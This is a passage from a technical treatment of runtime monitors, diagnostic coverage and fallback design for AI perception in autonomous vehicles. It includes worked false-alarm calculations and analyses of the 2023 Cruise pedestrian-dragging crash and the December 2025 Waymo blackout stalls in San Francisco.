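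Burton expects engineers to combine several measures. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) do this in a monitor design for Dstl, the British defence laboratory, with separate guards for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour.

To decide whether the combination is good enough, engineers set a required diagnostic coverage for each class of error. Burton writes the condition for class k as OTₖ ≥ DCₖ, where OTₖ is the share of errors that the measures catch and DCₖ is the share they need to catch. If every class meets this condition and the model meets its own performance targets, engineers can infer that the system is acceptably safe, although Burton stresses that the evidence supports this conclusion but does not prove it.

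Setting a coverage target for each class of error prevents a high average from hiding a poorly covered class. Suppose a model makes 100 hazardous errors: 80 phantom obstacles, 15 missed pedestrians and 5 wrong labels, such as a cyclist classified as a parked bicycle. The measures catch 99% of the phantoms, 80% of the missed pedestrians and none of the wrong labels. That leaves 0.8 + 3 + 5 = 8.8 errors, so the average coverage is 91%. But wrong labels have grown from 5% of the original errors to 57% of those that remain.

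The zero is realistic because Burton's example analysis of a pedestrian detector lists no operation-time measure for incorrect classification, so engineers have to reduce those errors through better training. Phantom detections are easier to filter out, so engineers can tune the model to report pedestrians more readily, accepting more phantoms in exchange for fewer misses.

Because these classes describe errors rather than their causes, they are useful for problems that nobody has found yet. A new triggering condition will usually produce a familiar kind of error, such as a missed pedestrian. However, engineers can measure coverage only under the conditions they test. If a new condition also affects the checker, the measured coverage no longer applies.

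### When one cause defeats both

Suppose a model makes one hazardous error per 100,000 miles and a checker misses 1% of them. If the checker's failures are independent of the model's, one error per 10 million miles gets through. Now suppose 5% of the model's errors have causes that also make the checker fail. The checker misses all of those and 1% of the rest, or 5.95% in total. One error then gets through every 1.7 million miles, about six times as often. In the invented fleet, that means one every eight days instead of every 50.

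Improving the checker barely helps. If it missed only 0.1% of the errors it could detect, one error would still get through every 2 million miles. If engineers instead left the checker as it was and reduced errors with causes shared by the model and the checker from 5% to 1% of the total, one would get through every 5 million miles. They should therefore identify those shared causes before they spend money on making the checker more accurate.

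Separate development does not guarantee independent errors. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two American universities separately wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program from the same specification. Each version was reliable when run on a million test cases, and six never failed. But on 1,255 of the test cases, at least two versions failed, when independent failures would have produced only about 126 such cases. Some of the students had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem.

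AI models also tend to make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had chosen at random among three wrong answers, they would have agreed a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and architectures differed.

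Neither result gives a figure for driving, but both cast doubt on the suggestion in ISO/IEC TR 5469 that engineers train several models independently so that the models are unlikely to fail on the same cases. The document also advises using simulation to show that redundant networks have no common-cause failures. Simulation can reveal only the shared failures that the simulator reproduces, which may not include those caused by an unforeseen triggering condition.

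A checker that uses a different source of information seems a better defence than a second network on the same camera. Fog that hides a sign from the camera has little effect on a radar, although a radar cannot read the sign. Hawkins's GPS check also shares almost nothing with the camera, but it indicates only where a sign should be. These examples suggest that a more independent checker is less likely to determine exactly the same thing as the model.

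### Monitors that need AI themselves

A distance check works only if some component can reliably find the obstacles. Finding obstacles is a perception problem, which is why engineers used AI in the first place. Fenn and colleagues describe this circularity and note that many detectors of out-of-distribution inputs are themselves learned models. They also discuss a 2020 paper by Jha, Rushby and Shankar, which argued that the main system's perception will surely be more capable than the monitor's. If so, the monitor may sometimes reject a correct decision because its perception is worse.

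One option is to give the monitor an easier task than identifying objects. To stop before hitting the van, the car needs to detect that something solid is 18 metres ahead. A lidar can measure that distance without using a learned model or identifying the object as a van. This causes more false alarms, because lidars also pick up reflections from spray and exhaust fumes.

The monitor can also measure the conditions instead of the scene. Fenn and colleagues describe a variant in which a separate sensor detects conditions that degrade the model, such as low light. A fog sensor would protect against every error the model makes in thick fog, including those engineers have not discovered. But engineers must already know that fog degrades the model.

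Jackson and colleagues (2021) proposed certified control, in which the complex system must supply evidence that its planned action is safe, and a small trusted program checks that evidence. To show that the lane is clear, for example, the complex system might submit lidar points, and the checker would confirm that they cover the lane densely enough to exclude an obstacle within the stopping distance. This check is much simpler than interpreting the whole scene. However, the checker still needs genuine sensor data, and the method works only for dangers that engineers can express as a checkable rule.

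Jha, Rushby and Shankar preferred a monitor that builds a model of the surroundings from the same inputs as the main system. This avoids giving the monitor poorer sensors, but it loses the protection of separate sensors.

If none of these options is sufficient, the monitor may have to use AI. ISO/IEC TR 5469 permits this, but engineers then have to consider how independent the monitor is from the main system. Even a mediocre AI monitor can be worthwhile. If 5% of the model's errors also made the monitor fail, and it missed 10% of the rest, the distance between uncaught errors would increase from 100,000 miles to about 690,000, compared with 10 million for the independent checker.

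## Building and testing runtime monitors

Developers of a monitor for undiscovered insufficiencies have no examples of them to test it with, so they have to pick something measurable for it to track that tends to change when the AI system goes wrong.

### What a monitor can observe

Some monitors check only whether the input is good enough to use. *Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) describes one for a Renault factory that uses a neural network to judge from photographs whether rear-axle welds are sound. The network performed much worse on photographs that were too dark, bright or blurred, so the monitor raises an alarm when brightness or blur leaves a fixed range. When an independent laboratory tested the monitor on 11,000 photographs, it caught between 90% and 100% of the clearly degraded ones but still raised too many false alarms.

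An input monitor can also compare each picture with the training data. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built one for a network that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. The monitor calculates each picture's brightness, colour saturation, amount of edges and entropy (how varied the pixels are), and rejects the picture if any of these is more extreme than in nearly all the training pictures.

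Other sensors can show whether the system is inside its ODD. For the same network, Dario and colleagues built a monitor that uses the aircraft's position and tilt instead of the picture. It checks whether they fall within the range of approach paths in the ODD. A real aircraft could get both measurements from GPS and motion sensors. Engineers can easily verify such simple rules, but they do not show whether the network works inside the ODD.

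Monitors can also check the network's internal state. Before it gives an answer, a network turns a picture into a long list of numbers called features, and similar pictures usually have similar features. One method draws boxes around the features of training examples that the network handled correctly, and raises an alarm when a new picture's features fall outside every box. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a more specific check, in which engineers first identify the features the network needs to locate a runway. The monitor would then discard the answer if those features are missing, even when the picture looks normal and the output has a high confidence score.

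Output monitors are often the easiest to add. A classifier usually attaches a confidence score to its answer, and a monitor can reject answers with low scores. A monitor can also compare the answers of several networks, although networks often make the same errors. It can also check for consistency over time, since a stop sign should not vanish while the car is driving towards it.

### One algorithm from start to finish

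A common way to monitor features uses the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how much the data normally vary in each direction. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) sets out a version that engineers could apply to a network that classifies traffic signs:

1. **Fit.** Run the training pictures through the network and record the features z of each. Divide each z by its length, so that every feature vector has length 1. For each class of sign c, calculate the mean μ_c. Then calculate one covariance matrix Σ for all classes, which describes how features scatter around their class means, and add a tiny constant to its diagonal so that it has an inverse.
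2. **Score.** Normalise the features of a new picture in the same way and calculate its squared distance from each class, (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c). The score is the smallest of these distances.
3. **Set the threshold.** Calculate the scores of ordinary pictures that played no part in the fitting. Choose a threshold that, for example, 95% of them fall below.
4. **Raise the alarm** whenever a new picture scores above the threshold.

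Suppose there are only two features, which vary independently, and pictures of stop signs have a standard deviation of 0.2 in the first and 0.05 in the second. A new picture that differs from the stop-sign mean by 0.2 in only the first feature has a squared distance of (0.2/0.2)² = 1. A picture that differs by 0.2 in only the second has a squared distance of (0.2/0.05)² = 16. The second picture is much more unusual, although both are the same straight-line distance from the mean.

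In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) found that the Mahalanobis method worked well on some networks and poorly on others because the lengths of the feature vectors varied in ways that broke its statistical assumptions. Dividing each vector by its length consistently improved results across 44 models. Good results on the old network may not carry over to the new one, so engineers who replace or retrain a network should refit its monitor and test it again.

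Researchers often use the 95% threshold, at which 5% of ordinary pictures trigger the alarm. This would be useless in a car, because a camera that takes ten pictures a second would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average. At 30 miles an hour, the camera takes about 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 miles, so limiting false alarms to one per 1,000 miles requires a false alarm rate below one in a million pictures. Engineers can get closer to this rate by ignoring alarms that do not persist, but waiting for five pictures in a row to trigger the alarm takes half a second, in which the car travels nearly seven metres.

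### Two hundred false alarms a day

Suppose engineers achieve a rate of one false alarm per 1,000 miles, the AI system makes one hazardous error per 100,000 miles, and the monitor detects 90% of these errors. Over 100,000 miles, the monitor will raise an average of 0.9 real alarms and 100 false ones, so fewer than 1% of alarms are real. A hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars driving a total of 200,000 miles a day would have about 200 false alarms and two hazardous errors a day, and the monitor would miss an average of one error every five days.

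Most alarms are false because hazardous errors are so rare, not because the monitor is especially bad. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one per 110,000 miles. Raising the threshold would lower that rate, but the monitor would also miss more errors.

Whether 0.9 real alarms justify 100 false ones depends on what the car does when the alarm sounds. Let p be the chance that an undetected error leads to a crash, and q the chance that a false alarm does, perhaps because a car behind runs into the braking car. Over 100,000 miles, the monitor prevents up to 0.9p crashes and causes 100q. If the crashes are equally severe, the monitor improves safety only when q is less than 0.009p. If p is 10%, this means that fewer than about one in 1,100 false alarms can lead to a crash. Slowing down gently might meet that condition, but an emergency stop on a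 motorway might not. Designers therefore have to choose the alarm threshold and the car's response together.

Engineers can measure false alarms much sooner than missed errors. By the rule of three, 3,000 miles without a false alarm would show with 95% confidence that the monitor raises at most one per 1,000 miles. If hazardous errors occur once per 100,000 miles, engineers would have to drive 10 million miles to see 100 of them and count how many the monitor catches. Most tests of monitors therefore use artificial errors or a substitute for errors, usually unfamiliar inputs.

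### Why unfamiliar does not mean wrong

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argued in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that detecting unfamiliar inputs is a poor substitute for detecting a network's errors. Their network classified 94% of small photographs correctly, and still classified 80% correctly when they raised the brightness by one level. A perfect out-of-distribution detector that treated the brightened photographs as unfamiliar would reject four correct answers for every wrong one. It would also accept every error on the original photographs, because those are familiar.

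To measure the effect, they paired each of three sets of ordinary images with nine kinds of unfamiliar input, including new classes of object, blurred pictures and deliberate attacks. Testing two networks on each pairing gave 54 scenarios. They then simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector by correctly labelling every image as familiar or unfamiliar. The simulated detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most scenarios with new classes of object, which should have suited it best because the network is always wrong on them. It did worse on altered images.

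These percentages depend on the mixture of images in the test. If 1% of inputs are unfamiliar and the network fails on all of them, but also on 1% of familiar inputs, a perfect out-of-distribution detector catches only about half of the errors. Unfamiliar inputs are probably much rarer on the road than in the researchers' test sets, so a detector could catch a smaller share of errors there than in the tests.

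Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors. The ranking changed when they scored the monitors on how well they caught the network's errors instead of unfamiliar inputs, so an engineer who relies on the usual test could choose the wrong monitor. They recommended testing against errors. They also suggested removing the training images that the network gets wrong before fitting the monitor, so that they don't count as examples of normal operation. This raised the average share of errors caught by a box monitor from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in the share of alarms that were correct.

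### Harm avoided and availability lost

Catching an error is useful only if it prevents harm, and many errors would have caused none. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, therefore proposed judging a monitor by its effect on the whole system. They defined three measures:

- Safety gain is the amount of hazard that the monitor removes.
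- Residual hazard is the amount that remains with the monitor in place. Added to the safety gain, it gives the hazard without a monitor.
- Availability cost is the amount of useful operation that the monitor takes away.

Researchers tested a runtime monitor in 53 simulated drives in which a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars. They degraded the camera images with smoke, glare, noise and other effects. The monitor stopped the car if the contrast was too low or if a detected object appeared in an implausible way. When scored frame by frame on detection errors, the monitor looked good. It caught about three-quarters of them and reduced availability by only 6.5%.

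The same monitor looked much worse when scored on accidents. Without the monitor, the car hit the pedestrian in 15% of the drives. The monitor prevented half of these accidents but reduced the car's availability by 80%. This loss of availability is partly a product of the simulation, in which the car stopped at the first alarm and never moved again. A car that could resume its journey would lose less. Even a generous correction for this would still leave a large gap between the two ways of scoring.

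False alarms can also reduce safety. Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor for a drone that has to choose an emergency landing site. The monitor rejected about 80% of the unsafe sites, but it reduced the hazard of the site the drone chose by only about a third. It sometimes wrongly rejected the only good site.

Engineers can estimate a monitor's effects by running the same simulated journeys with and without it, as *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes. They can then count the accidents it prevents and the unnecessary interventions it makes.

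### A comparison with chance

The runway experiment by Dario and colleagues shows how much work remains. Their network made an error in 20% of 2,212 test pictures. The researchers measured how many of those errors each monitor caught and how many correct answers it rejected. A monitor that rejected pictures at random would catch the same share of errors as the share of pictures it rejected, which makes a useful comparison:

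| Monitor | Errors caught | Pictures rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft position and tilt | 23% | 21% |
| Brightness and other picture properties | 20% | 19% |
| Boxes around internal features | 20% | 11% |
| All of them together | 48% | 41% |

Only the feature monitor was clearly better than chance. Together, the monitors caught nearly half of the errors, but a random monitor with the same rejection rate would have caught 41%. The monitors also rejected pictures that the network had handled correctly, and these false alarms made up 31% of all test pictures. Dario and colleagues concluded that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

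These were simple monitors on a small network, tested against a strict definition of error, so better designs could catch many more errors. Judging an ODD monitor by the errors it catches is also a little unfair, since it is not designed to find errors inside the ODD. Still, an architect cannot assume that three kinds of monitor will together catch most errors.

On pictures with heavy artificial fog, the network's error rate rose to 29%. The picture-property monitor caught 96% of those errors but rejected 95% of all pictures, which in effect switched the network off. That is reasonable if dense fog is rare and the vehicle has a safe response. In light fog, the same monitor rejected 40% of the pictures and caught only 37% of the errors, so it was no better than rejecting pictures at random. The feature monitor caught 27% of the errors in heavy fog, perhaps because the fog also distorted the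 features it relied on.

For Hawkins's sign detector, a simple image check may therefore work as a cutoff for dense fog, but it helps much less in the intermediate conditions where the network is usually right.

### Vision-language models as monitors

Some hazards are unusual only in context, such as a stop sign printed on a billboard or traffic lights on the back of a lorry. A vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text as input, can use that context to work out that neither applies to the car.

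In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) tested such a model as an observer that would run beside the main driving system and hand over to a fallback when it detected an anomaly. Compression and faster software cut the time per decision from about 25 seconds to half a second. However, one compressed version recognised only 47% of pictures of damaged roads, although 83% of its alarms were correct. On video, the same version caught only 10.6% of anomalies. Engineers should therefore test the exact compressed version they will install, on the kind of input it will receive.

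*Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks whether a car reacted correctly to a scene, rather than whether the scene is strange. The monitor uses video that ends before the car's decisive action to predict what the car should do, such as continue or stop. It then compares the prediction with what the car did. In 235 computer-generated clips, it caught 85 of 110 wrong reactions and raised false alarms on 15 of 125 correct ones. A simpler version that judged the whole video in one step caught 59 wrong reactions and raised nine false alarms.

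The overall score does not show how often the monitor missed failures to react to a real hazard, which are usually more dangerous than needless reactions. In a variant of the test, it caught only 19 of 40 such failures, compared with 65 of 70 needless reactions, such as braking for a picture of a stop sign. Half of the monitor's 42 errors in that variant came from a single family of scenes involving a mural, so the results also depend heavily on which scenes the researchers chose.

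The variant took a median of 46.9 seconds to reach a verdict, during which a car at 30 miles an hour travels about 630 metres. This is too slow to prevent a crash, but the method could help engineers sort recordings after a drive. These experiments used models small enough to run on a single processor. Larger models would probably recognise more hazards, but they might take longer.

A ship has more time to react. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) describes a detector for autonomous vessels that checks about one picture every one or two seconds. In a small test with artificial hazards, it caught every hazard and raised false alarms on about 4% of normal pictures. At that rate, a vessel would have roughly 70 to 140 false alarms an hour.

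### What familiar data cannot teach

Better models may improve these results, but there is also a theoretical limit. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues asked whether any training method can guarantee a good out-of-distribution detector when it receives only familiar examples. To succeed, the method must approach the best possible detector as the number of examples grows, whatever kind of unfamiliar input turns up later.

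It has been proved that no method can learn to detect unfamiliar conditions in every setting from familiar examples alone. One obstacle is that familiar and unfamiliar conditions can produce the same hazy picture. The best decision then depends on how common the unfamiliar conditions are, which familiar examples don't show.

The guarantee can fail even without overlap, because many boundaries between familiar and unfamiliar inputs would fit any set of examples the engineers collect, no matter how large the set. A pocket of unfamiliar inputs could lie between any two familiar ones, and the engineers could not detect it from the training data.

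A guarantee becomes possible if engineers can justify further assumptions. Fang and colleagues showed that detection is learnable when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) proved in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that detection is also learnable when there is a minimum distance between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Engineers can tell in advance how many examples they need if the familiar inputs also lie within a region of limited size, but otherwise they may not be able to. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work better than the pessimistic theorems imply because real data have properties like these.

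Such a gap is plausible when a sign classifier receives a picture of a cow. It is less plausible for fog, which thickens gradually, or for a sign that gets a little dirtier every year. Many triggering conditions are probably gradual. The theorems rule out a monitor guaranteed to work in every unfamiliar condition, but not one that works well on dense fog.

According to *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022), engineers preparing an assurance argument can measure a detector's false alarm rate but cannot justify an absolute figure for its detection rate, because they have no representative sample of inputs from outside the system's intended scope. Simple checks are easier to quantify. For example, if a car system is intended only for Germany, half of its uses outside the intended scope happen because the car has left the country,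 and a location check catches 99% of those, then the check catches 49.5% of all uses outside the scope. But the one-half figure is an estimate that depends partly on expert opinion, and undiscovered conditions could make it wrong.

### Tuning a monitor on its own test

Published detection rates are also often too optimistic because some researchers set a monitor's threshold using examples of the same kind of anomaly they later test it on. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* by testing 24 monitors on nine kinds of problem, including new objects, blur and deliberate attacks, and setting each threshold in four ways.

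Dang and colleagues got the best results when they tuned the monitors' thresholds on ordinary images plus examples of the problem being tested. Adding examples of the other eight problems instead did not help overall, and it sometimes made the threshold worse because the scores of such varied images spread out too widely. They found that engineers who do not know which problem to expect do better to tune on ordinary images alone.

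The score used to choose a monitor's threshold also matters. When researchers chose the threshold that maximised F1, a popular score, on the tuning data, the monitor rejected every test image in 116 of 864 experiments. They got more balanced results by maximising the geometric mean of the share of errors caught and the share of correct answers accepted. A monitor that rejects everything scores zero on this measure because it accepts no correct answers.

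An engineer who tunes a monitor on artificial haze should test it on something else, such as spray or low sun. This is closer to testing on an unforeseen condition than using more haze would be, but it does not show how the monitor will perform on a condition nobody foresaw.

Differences between datasets can also produce misleading results. Runwal and colleagues trained a conventional anomaly detector to separate clean roads from damaged ones, and it scored almost perfectly. But the images of clean and damaged roads came from different collections, taken with different cameras in different locations. The researchers concluded that the detector had mostly learned to tell the collections apart.

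### Confident errors

A monitor that reads only the network's features or confidence score is unlikely to detect an error when those values look normal. If a network gives a pedestrian the features of a typical statue, the Mahalanobis distance to the "statue" class will be small, and a monitor that uses this distance will accept the classification.

*Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) reports a simulated test of a runtime monitor for a pedestrian detector. The monitor checked that the detector's confidence in a pedestrian within 30 metres stayed above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. In 100 simulated drives with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector failed in 31, and the monitor caught 29 of those failures. In the two it missed, the detector had confidently classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue.

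The 94% detection rate is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers judged the detector by much the same rule that the monitor enforced. A rule about objects already classified as pedestrians would also be of little use when the detector missed someone entirely. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary drives, and Yang and Wang calculated from this that the false alarm rate was at most 3.6% per drive. If each drive were a mile long, that upper bound would still allow 36 false alarms per 1,000 miles.

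One proposed new rule forbids classifying a real pedestrian as a statue. To apply it, the monitor would have to establish that the object really was a pedestrian. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 works, notes that the correct answers are often unavailable while a system is running. Engineers could use the rule to find such errors in labelled recordings, but on the road the monitor would need independent evidence, such as body heat detected by a thermal camera.

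### Alarms that come too late

A monitor can detect an error correctly but too late to prevent a crash. The car in the earlier example can stop from 30 miles an hour in 18 metres, but it needs about 24 metres if the monitor adds a delay of half a second. At 60 miles an hour, the same delay increases the stopping distance from 65 metres to about 79. If a pedestrian stepped out 20 metres ahead of the slower car, the delay would prevent it from stopping in time, but a test that only checked whether the alarm sounded would count this as a success.

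Kaakai and Raffi suggest combining checks on the present with checks on the recent past and on the output's trend. Checking the recent past helps to confirm that an error is persistent but adds a delay, while a trend might give a warning before the output crosses a limit. They had results only for the checks on the present. Trends seem more promising for problems that build up, such as thickening fog, than for a pedestrian who appears suddenly.

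For each hazardous error, a test should record how much time was left to avoid the harm when the alarm sounded. Engineers can then count the error as caught only if the fallback could still have avoided the harm. Diagnostic coverage then depends on the car's speed and the fallback's response as well as on the monitor, so an alarm that is early enough in a side street may be too late on a motorway.

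## Designing degraded modes and fallbacks

A timely alarm prevents harm only if the car has something safe to do next. Because most alarms are false, a car that made an emergency stop at every alarm would cause crashes. Engineers therefore plan several responses of increasing severity.

### Five responses to an alarm

For each response, designers have to decide what triggers it, how quickly the car must carry it out, what must still work, and when the car may drive normally again. A design for the invented fleet might look like this:

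| Response | Entry condition | Time available | What must still work | Return to normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | The car can confirm less clear road than it needs to stop | 1–2 seconds | Brakes and a distance sensor | 30 seconds with a longer clear view |
| Widen margins | Nearby objects flicker in and out of detection | A few seconds | Detection of solid objects, even unidentified ones | 30 seconds without flicker |
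| Drop a function | A monitor keeps rejecting one kind of output | Until the car next needs the function | Everything the remaining functions use | A self-test after the trip |
| Ask a person | The car has a question it cannot settle | About 10 seconds for a driver, longer for remote staff if the car can wait | Safe driving or waiting in the meantime, and a way to reach the person | The person answers and the car's own checks agree |
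| Reach a minimal risk condition | Milder responses have failed or would take too long | 5–60 seconds | Brakes, steering, power and a separate view of the road | A person has checked the car and its surroundings |

The car can calculate its highest safe speed from the length of road it can confirm is clear. If that length is d metres, the speed is v = −at + √(a²t² + 2ad), where t is the reaction delay and a is the deceleration. This is the earlier stopping-distance formula, solved for speed. With 40 metres of clear road and a delay of 0.2 seconds, the limit is about 46 miles an hour on a dry road and 33 on a wet road, where the deceleration is halved. As fog thickens, the car slows gradually instead of driving at full speed until an alarm sounds.

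The condition for leaving a degraded mode should be stricter than the condition for entering it. In patchy fog, a car that used the same limit for both would repeatedly brake and accelerate, which would confuse the drivers behind it. A car that slows when its clear view drops below 40 metres might speed up again only after the view has stayed above 60 metres for 30 seconds.

A degraded mode can keep part of a function instead of dropping all of it. Dymond (2021), in *Graceful Degradation and Related Fields*, describes classifiers that give a coarser answer when they cannot give a precise one. For example, a disaster-response drone might recognise that land is flooded without identifying what kind of land is under the water. Hawkins's sign detector could similarly report "a sign that may require stopping" when it cannot read a sign in fog, and the car could then approach the junction slowly.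 This works only if the network detects that a sign is there.

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, used a scale of five degraded states, which it published in a review by the engineering firm Exponent (Cruise, 2024). In the mildest state, the car finished its shift before going for service. In the second, it could complete its trip under tighter limits. In the third, it had to pull over. In the fourth, a backup system slowed the car gradually while steering it away from places such as junctions. In the fifth, the car stopped quickly in its lane.

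Cruise defined all five states by malfunctions that the car detected in itself, so a functional insufficiency alone would not trigger any of them. To guard against insufficiencies, designers need other entry conditions, such as disagreement between sensors or contact with an object that the car cannot locate.

### What the fallback needs to see

A fallback, like a monitor, needs a source of information other than the perception that has failed. This is hardest to arrange when the car has to pull over, which can require more perception than driving straight on. The car has to find the edge of the road, check for cyclists and judge whether a gap is large enough. Stopping in the lane requires much less perception but leaves the car in traffic, so the car may be least able to reach the stopping place that seems safest.

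One way around this is to prepare the stop while perception still works. The car can continually store a path to a standstill and follow it if the cameras fail. From 60 miles an hour, a fairly gentle stop at 3 metres per second squared takes about nine seconds and 120 metres, so the path has to extend at least that far. The stored path will still fit the lanes and kerbs, but other road users will move during the stop, so the car still needs a separate radar or lidar to check for obstacles along the path. The fallback also needs power and brake control that keep working if the main computer fails.

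### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the next lane, in front of a Cruise robotaxi with nobody inside. Exponent calculated that the robotaxi would have avoided her if it had started to brake when she landed, 0.78 seconds before impact. It sent its first braking command about half a second later. The engineering review that Cruise published and Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, give the sequence that followed:

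| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at 18.6 miles an hour, and its software records a side collision |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, dragging her underneath |
| 3.8 | A wheel slips because her body is resisting the car's motion |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car's video and audio |
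| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheels' rotations triggers a degraded state |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

A Cruise car dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles an hour. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) explained that the software chose between pulling over and staying still based on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The software should have kept the car still after a frontal collision with a pedestrian.

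The software got the location wrong because it relied on the pedestrian's tracked position just before impact. By then, the lidars involved detected only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car. The edge of the car's lane was also mislabelled on the map, so the car kept searching for a better place to stop even though it was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to stop.

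Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed to the accident. Koopman cites this as a reason to look for functional insufficiencies as well as defects. The fallback had selected its manoeuvre using the object tracking that had just failed. A comparison of wheel speeds, which did not depend on tracking, finally stopped the car. Cruise had included this check to detect malfunctions, and without it the car might have dragged the pedestrian up to 100 feet.

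Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and developed an update that, according to the company, would have kept the car still in this collision. The update corrects the known problem. A more general rule would keep the car still after any contact with a person or an unidentified object until someone had confirmed that nobody was underneath. Koopman recommends at least a brief wait for remote staff. Here the wait would have been short, since staff connected within five seconds.

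However, the wait should not end automatically, because a person watching may still need time to understand what has happened. One remote worker saw the pedestrian on the bonnet and heard the bumps, yet the remote team initially described the crash as a minor collision. A safe rule would require a "yes" to a specific question, such as whether the pedestrian is visible and clear of the car.

Such a rule would leave more cars blocking traffic. Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier robotaxis stranded in the road may have encouraged Cruise to get cars out of the way quickly. If so, pressure to avoid blocking traffic made a different harm more likely.

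### When stopping is the hazard

The term "minimal risk condition" overstates how safe the condition is. Koopman points out that SAE J3016, the engineering standard that defines the term, uses it to mean only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily to the lowest possible level. A car that stops on a level crossing, or just past a bend on a motorway, is in a stable state but a very dangerous place.

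Stopped cars can also endanger people far from them. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to cross. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog.

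Waymo (2026) later gave California's utilities regulator a more detailed account. Some signals failed around noon, but the cars had no notable difficulty for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual level, and some cars sat at junctions waiting for an answer. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The cars continued by themselves after more than 96% of these stops. Waymo said some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

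City agencies described the same evening in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A stalled robotaxi delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, another blocked a fire crew on its way to a fire, and one public transport vehicle lost 41 minutes. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended rides, because the suspension did not clear the streets.

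KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo's roadside teams and tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and emergency crews moved two more. KQED and SFCTA, the county transportation authority, both describe more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure is the number of stops, not cars.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the disruption looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Each car that asked for confirmation and waited was behaving as its designers intended. But the protocol dated from Waymo's early deployment, and Waymo acknowledged that it was refining the protocol to match its current scale. In ISO 21448 terms, this looks like an insufficiency of specification that depended on fleet size, so testing one car at a dark junction would not have revealed it.

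### How many people must be ready to help

Suppose each of the invented fleet's 1,000 cars needs help from remote staff once every ten hours, and each request takes one minute to handle. That is 100 requests an hour, or 100 minutes of work, which keeps an average of 1.7 people busy.

Four people can serve 1,000 cars on an ordinary day. Two would be too few, because requests sometimes come close together. If requests arrive at random and vary in length around the one-minute average, standard queueing formulas give an average wait of more than two minutes with two staff and less than three seconds with four.

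In a citywide disruption, each car might need help six times an hour. The resulting 6,000 requests an hour would keep 100 people busy, 60 times as many as usual.

Waymo has far more staff than this ordinary-day calculation would require. It had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars (Waymo, 2026). At that ratio, the invented fleet would have 23 agents, nearly 14 times as many as its average load requires. In the disruption, they could answer only 23 requests a minute. Each car would get an answer about once every 43 minutes and then drive for ten minutes before it needed another, so more than three-quarters of the fleet would be stopped at any moment.

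Ordinary records would give little warning of this. Requests on a normal day have unrelated causes, such as a double-parked van in one street and a burst pipe in another, so they largely average out. If the fleet makes an average of 100 independent requests an hour, the hourly total will almost always be between 70 and 130. A power cut has the same effect on every car in the area at once, so their requests no longer average out.

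An event that increases demand for help can also reduce its supply. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the San Francisco outage knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic signals. It also cut power at some of Waymo's own facilities, and the city's emergency line received about 40% more calls than on an average day. This was a citywide common-cause failure. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others. Staff may then have to move cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system handles each request separately.

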